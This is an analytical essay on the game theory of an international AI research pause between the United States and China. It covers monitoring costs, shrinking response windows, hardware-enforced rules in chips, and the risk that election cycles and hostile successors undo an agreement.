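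### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Stopping AI research doesn't stop companies from building data centres, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that this steadily weakens an agreement to pause. In the paper's scenario, one country is six months ahead when both stop. If the other country then resumed in secret, it would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its early progress would come from learning from the leader, and it would have less to learn as the gap closed. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A secret project that started later would have more computing power and catch up sooner, leaving the leader less time to respond, even though neither country's AI had improved before it started.

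In the notation used so far, Gan's example has T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6, as totals instead of payoffs per round. Let m now be the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret project, and w the response window in months. The project stays hidden throughout the window with probability e^(−mw), so restraint is the better choice when

m ≥ ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / w,

which is 0.383/w here. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months.

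| Month of the pause | Response window | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring | Payoff from an open race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1 |

The countries can therefore sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it for as long as the game applies, which is 31.8 months. After that, a secret project could not catch up before the end of the 36-month pause assumed in the example. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain an agreement even at the start.

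Other assumptions affect the limit as much. If the leader needs two months to restart its own research, or if computing power doubles every three months, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, it rises to 25.5 months, because restraint is then worth more. In the main example, the trailing country's research effort equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. If it had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the standard cost of monitoring. Whether an agreement is possible therefore depends heavily on China's actual computing power. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, which would make an agreement more feasible if he is right.

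An agreement could also limit the growth of computing power. Gan assumes this growth will continue, but without it the response window would not shrink.

The minimum level of monitoring in this example makes cheating unattractive, but a secret project would still have a 68% chance of catching up before it is detected. The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But in Gan's own simulation, if a trailing country cheated for the full 36 months, it would overtake the leader, and the leader would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts after restarting.

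A very dangerous race can make cooperation harder to sustain in Gan's model, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a high hazard leaves pacing as the only stable outcome. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe from a race at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly. The models differ because a country that breaks out alone in Gan's game can win lasting control if it survives, which makes the gamble more attractive.

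### Presidential terms and a plan to 2040

Both of Gan's periods are shorter than a four-year presidential term. A pause that began on inauguration day in January 2029 would reach the 18.9-month limit in August 2030 and the 31.8-month limit in September 2031, well before the next presidential election. But negotiators can't count on starting on inauguration day. If a pause were equally likely to begin in any month of a term, the chance of it running past the next inauguration day would be 39% for an 18.9-month pause and 66% for a 31.8-month pause.

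Longer plans can't avoid a change of president. Under Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. A president elected in 2028 would have to leave office by January 2037, during the pause. If the elections of 2032 and 2036 each had a 25% chance of bringing in a president who ended the agreement, it would have a 56% chance of surviving both.

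China has no competitive national elections, but Xi would turn 87 in 2040. A successor from the same party might keep the agreement, as Andropov and Chernenko kept most of Brezhnev's policies, or might change course as Gorbachev did.

The pause in Plan A would last five years, compared with three in Gan's example, so negotiators would need cheaper monitoring or limits on new computing power, in addition to political support.

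### Rules built into chips

A government could try to bind its successors through AI hardware. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device that would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case. The device could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work.

Devices built into chips could support two kinds of agreement. Under an agreement based on verification, the devices only report, and states respond to a breach themselves. Under one based on rules, the chips enforce the limits and accept new rules only when all or most member states have signed them electronically. A new government couldn't simply leave this second kind of agreement, because it couldn't change the rules on its own. It could still make new chips without the device, but that would take time and give the other side a chance to react, much like a long notice period.

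Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think verification would probably be more stable. If one state found a secret way around the rules, its rival's chips would stay locked while the cheating state moved ahead. Under verification, the rival could respond as soon as it detected the breach.

They support this with a simple calculation. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only when

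1.5 × 0.9 × (its chance of winning) > 1,

so it needs a chance of at least 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56%. Counting defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes cheating look less attractive than it probably is, as they acknowledge.

The comparison between verification and rules built into chips assumes that each government's aims stay the same, so a hostile successor would change it. Suppose a new government sees no danger of catastrophe and values winning at 2.5. An open race with even odds is then worth 1.25 to it, so it would leave a verification agreement even without a head start. Rules built into the chips would delay its exit. But if chips needed updates to keep working and every major state had to approve them, the new government could also hold up the other side's AI industry by refusing to sign. Verification therefore protects better against secret cheating,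 while built-in rules protect better against a sudden open exit, but only if both sides trust a device that engineers have yet to prove secure.

### Adding a change of government

None of these models includes a change of government on either side, and the players in the experiment never handed over to a successor. Roussel and colleagues list the four-year American election cycle among the things they leave out, and Gan does not model repeated renewals of an agreement.

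A rough extension of Gan's example suggests that the risk of a hostile successor matters a great deal. If such a successor turns the pause into an open race with probability h before either side has benefited from it, the payoff from restraint falls from 2.5 to 2.5 − 1.5h. The extension also assumes that the successor arrives too late to affect a secret project that has already caught up, so the temptation to cheat stays the same.

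| Chance of a hostile successor | Shortest response window that allows cooperation | How long cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9 months | 18.9 months |
| 5% | 8.2 months | About 13 months |
| 10% | 9.8 months | About 8 months |
| 20% | 13.6 months | Not at all |

The limit is about 16%, far below the limit of 73% at each election in the earlier example with the standing payoffs. In that example, restraint was worth much more than a single round of cheating. Here the two sides gain less from restraint, have to pay for monitoring, and face a rival who may catch up before they can respond. A successor who was friendlier to restraint would instead make the pause worth more.

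A hostile government may also do damage that the next one can't reverse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evenly matched developers who have raced past the safety threshold will pause only if safety work can catch up soon enough. Under the invented figures used earlier, each year of racing takes a year of safety work to make up. The developers will still pause after 2.3 years of racing if the hazard is 10%, or after 3.4 years if it is 15%, but not much later. After a full four-year term of racing, neither side would gain from pausing, even if a new president wanted to return to restraint.
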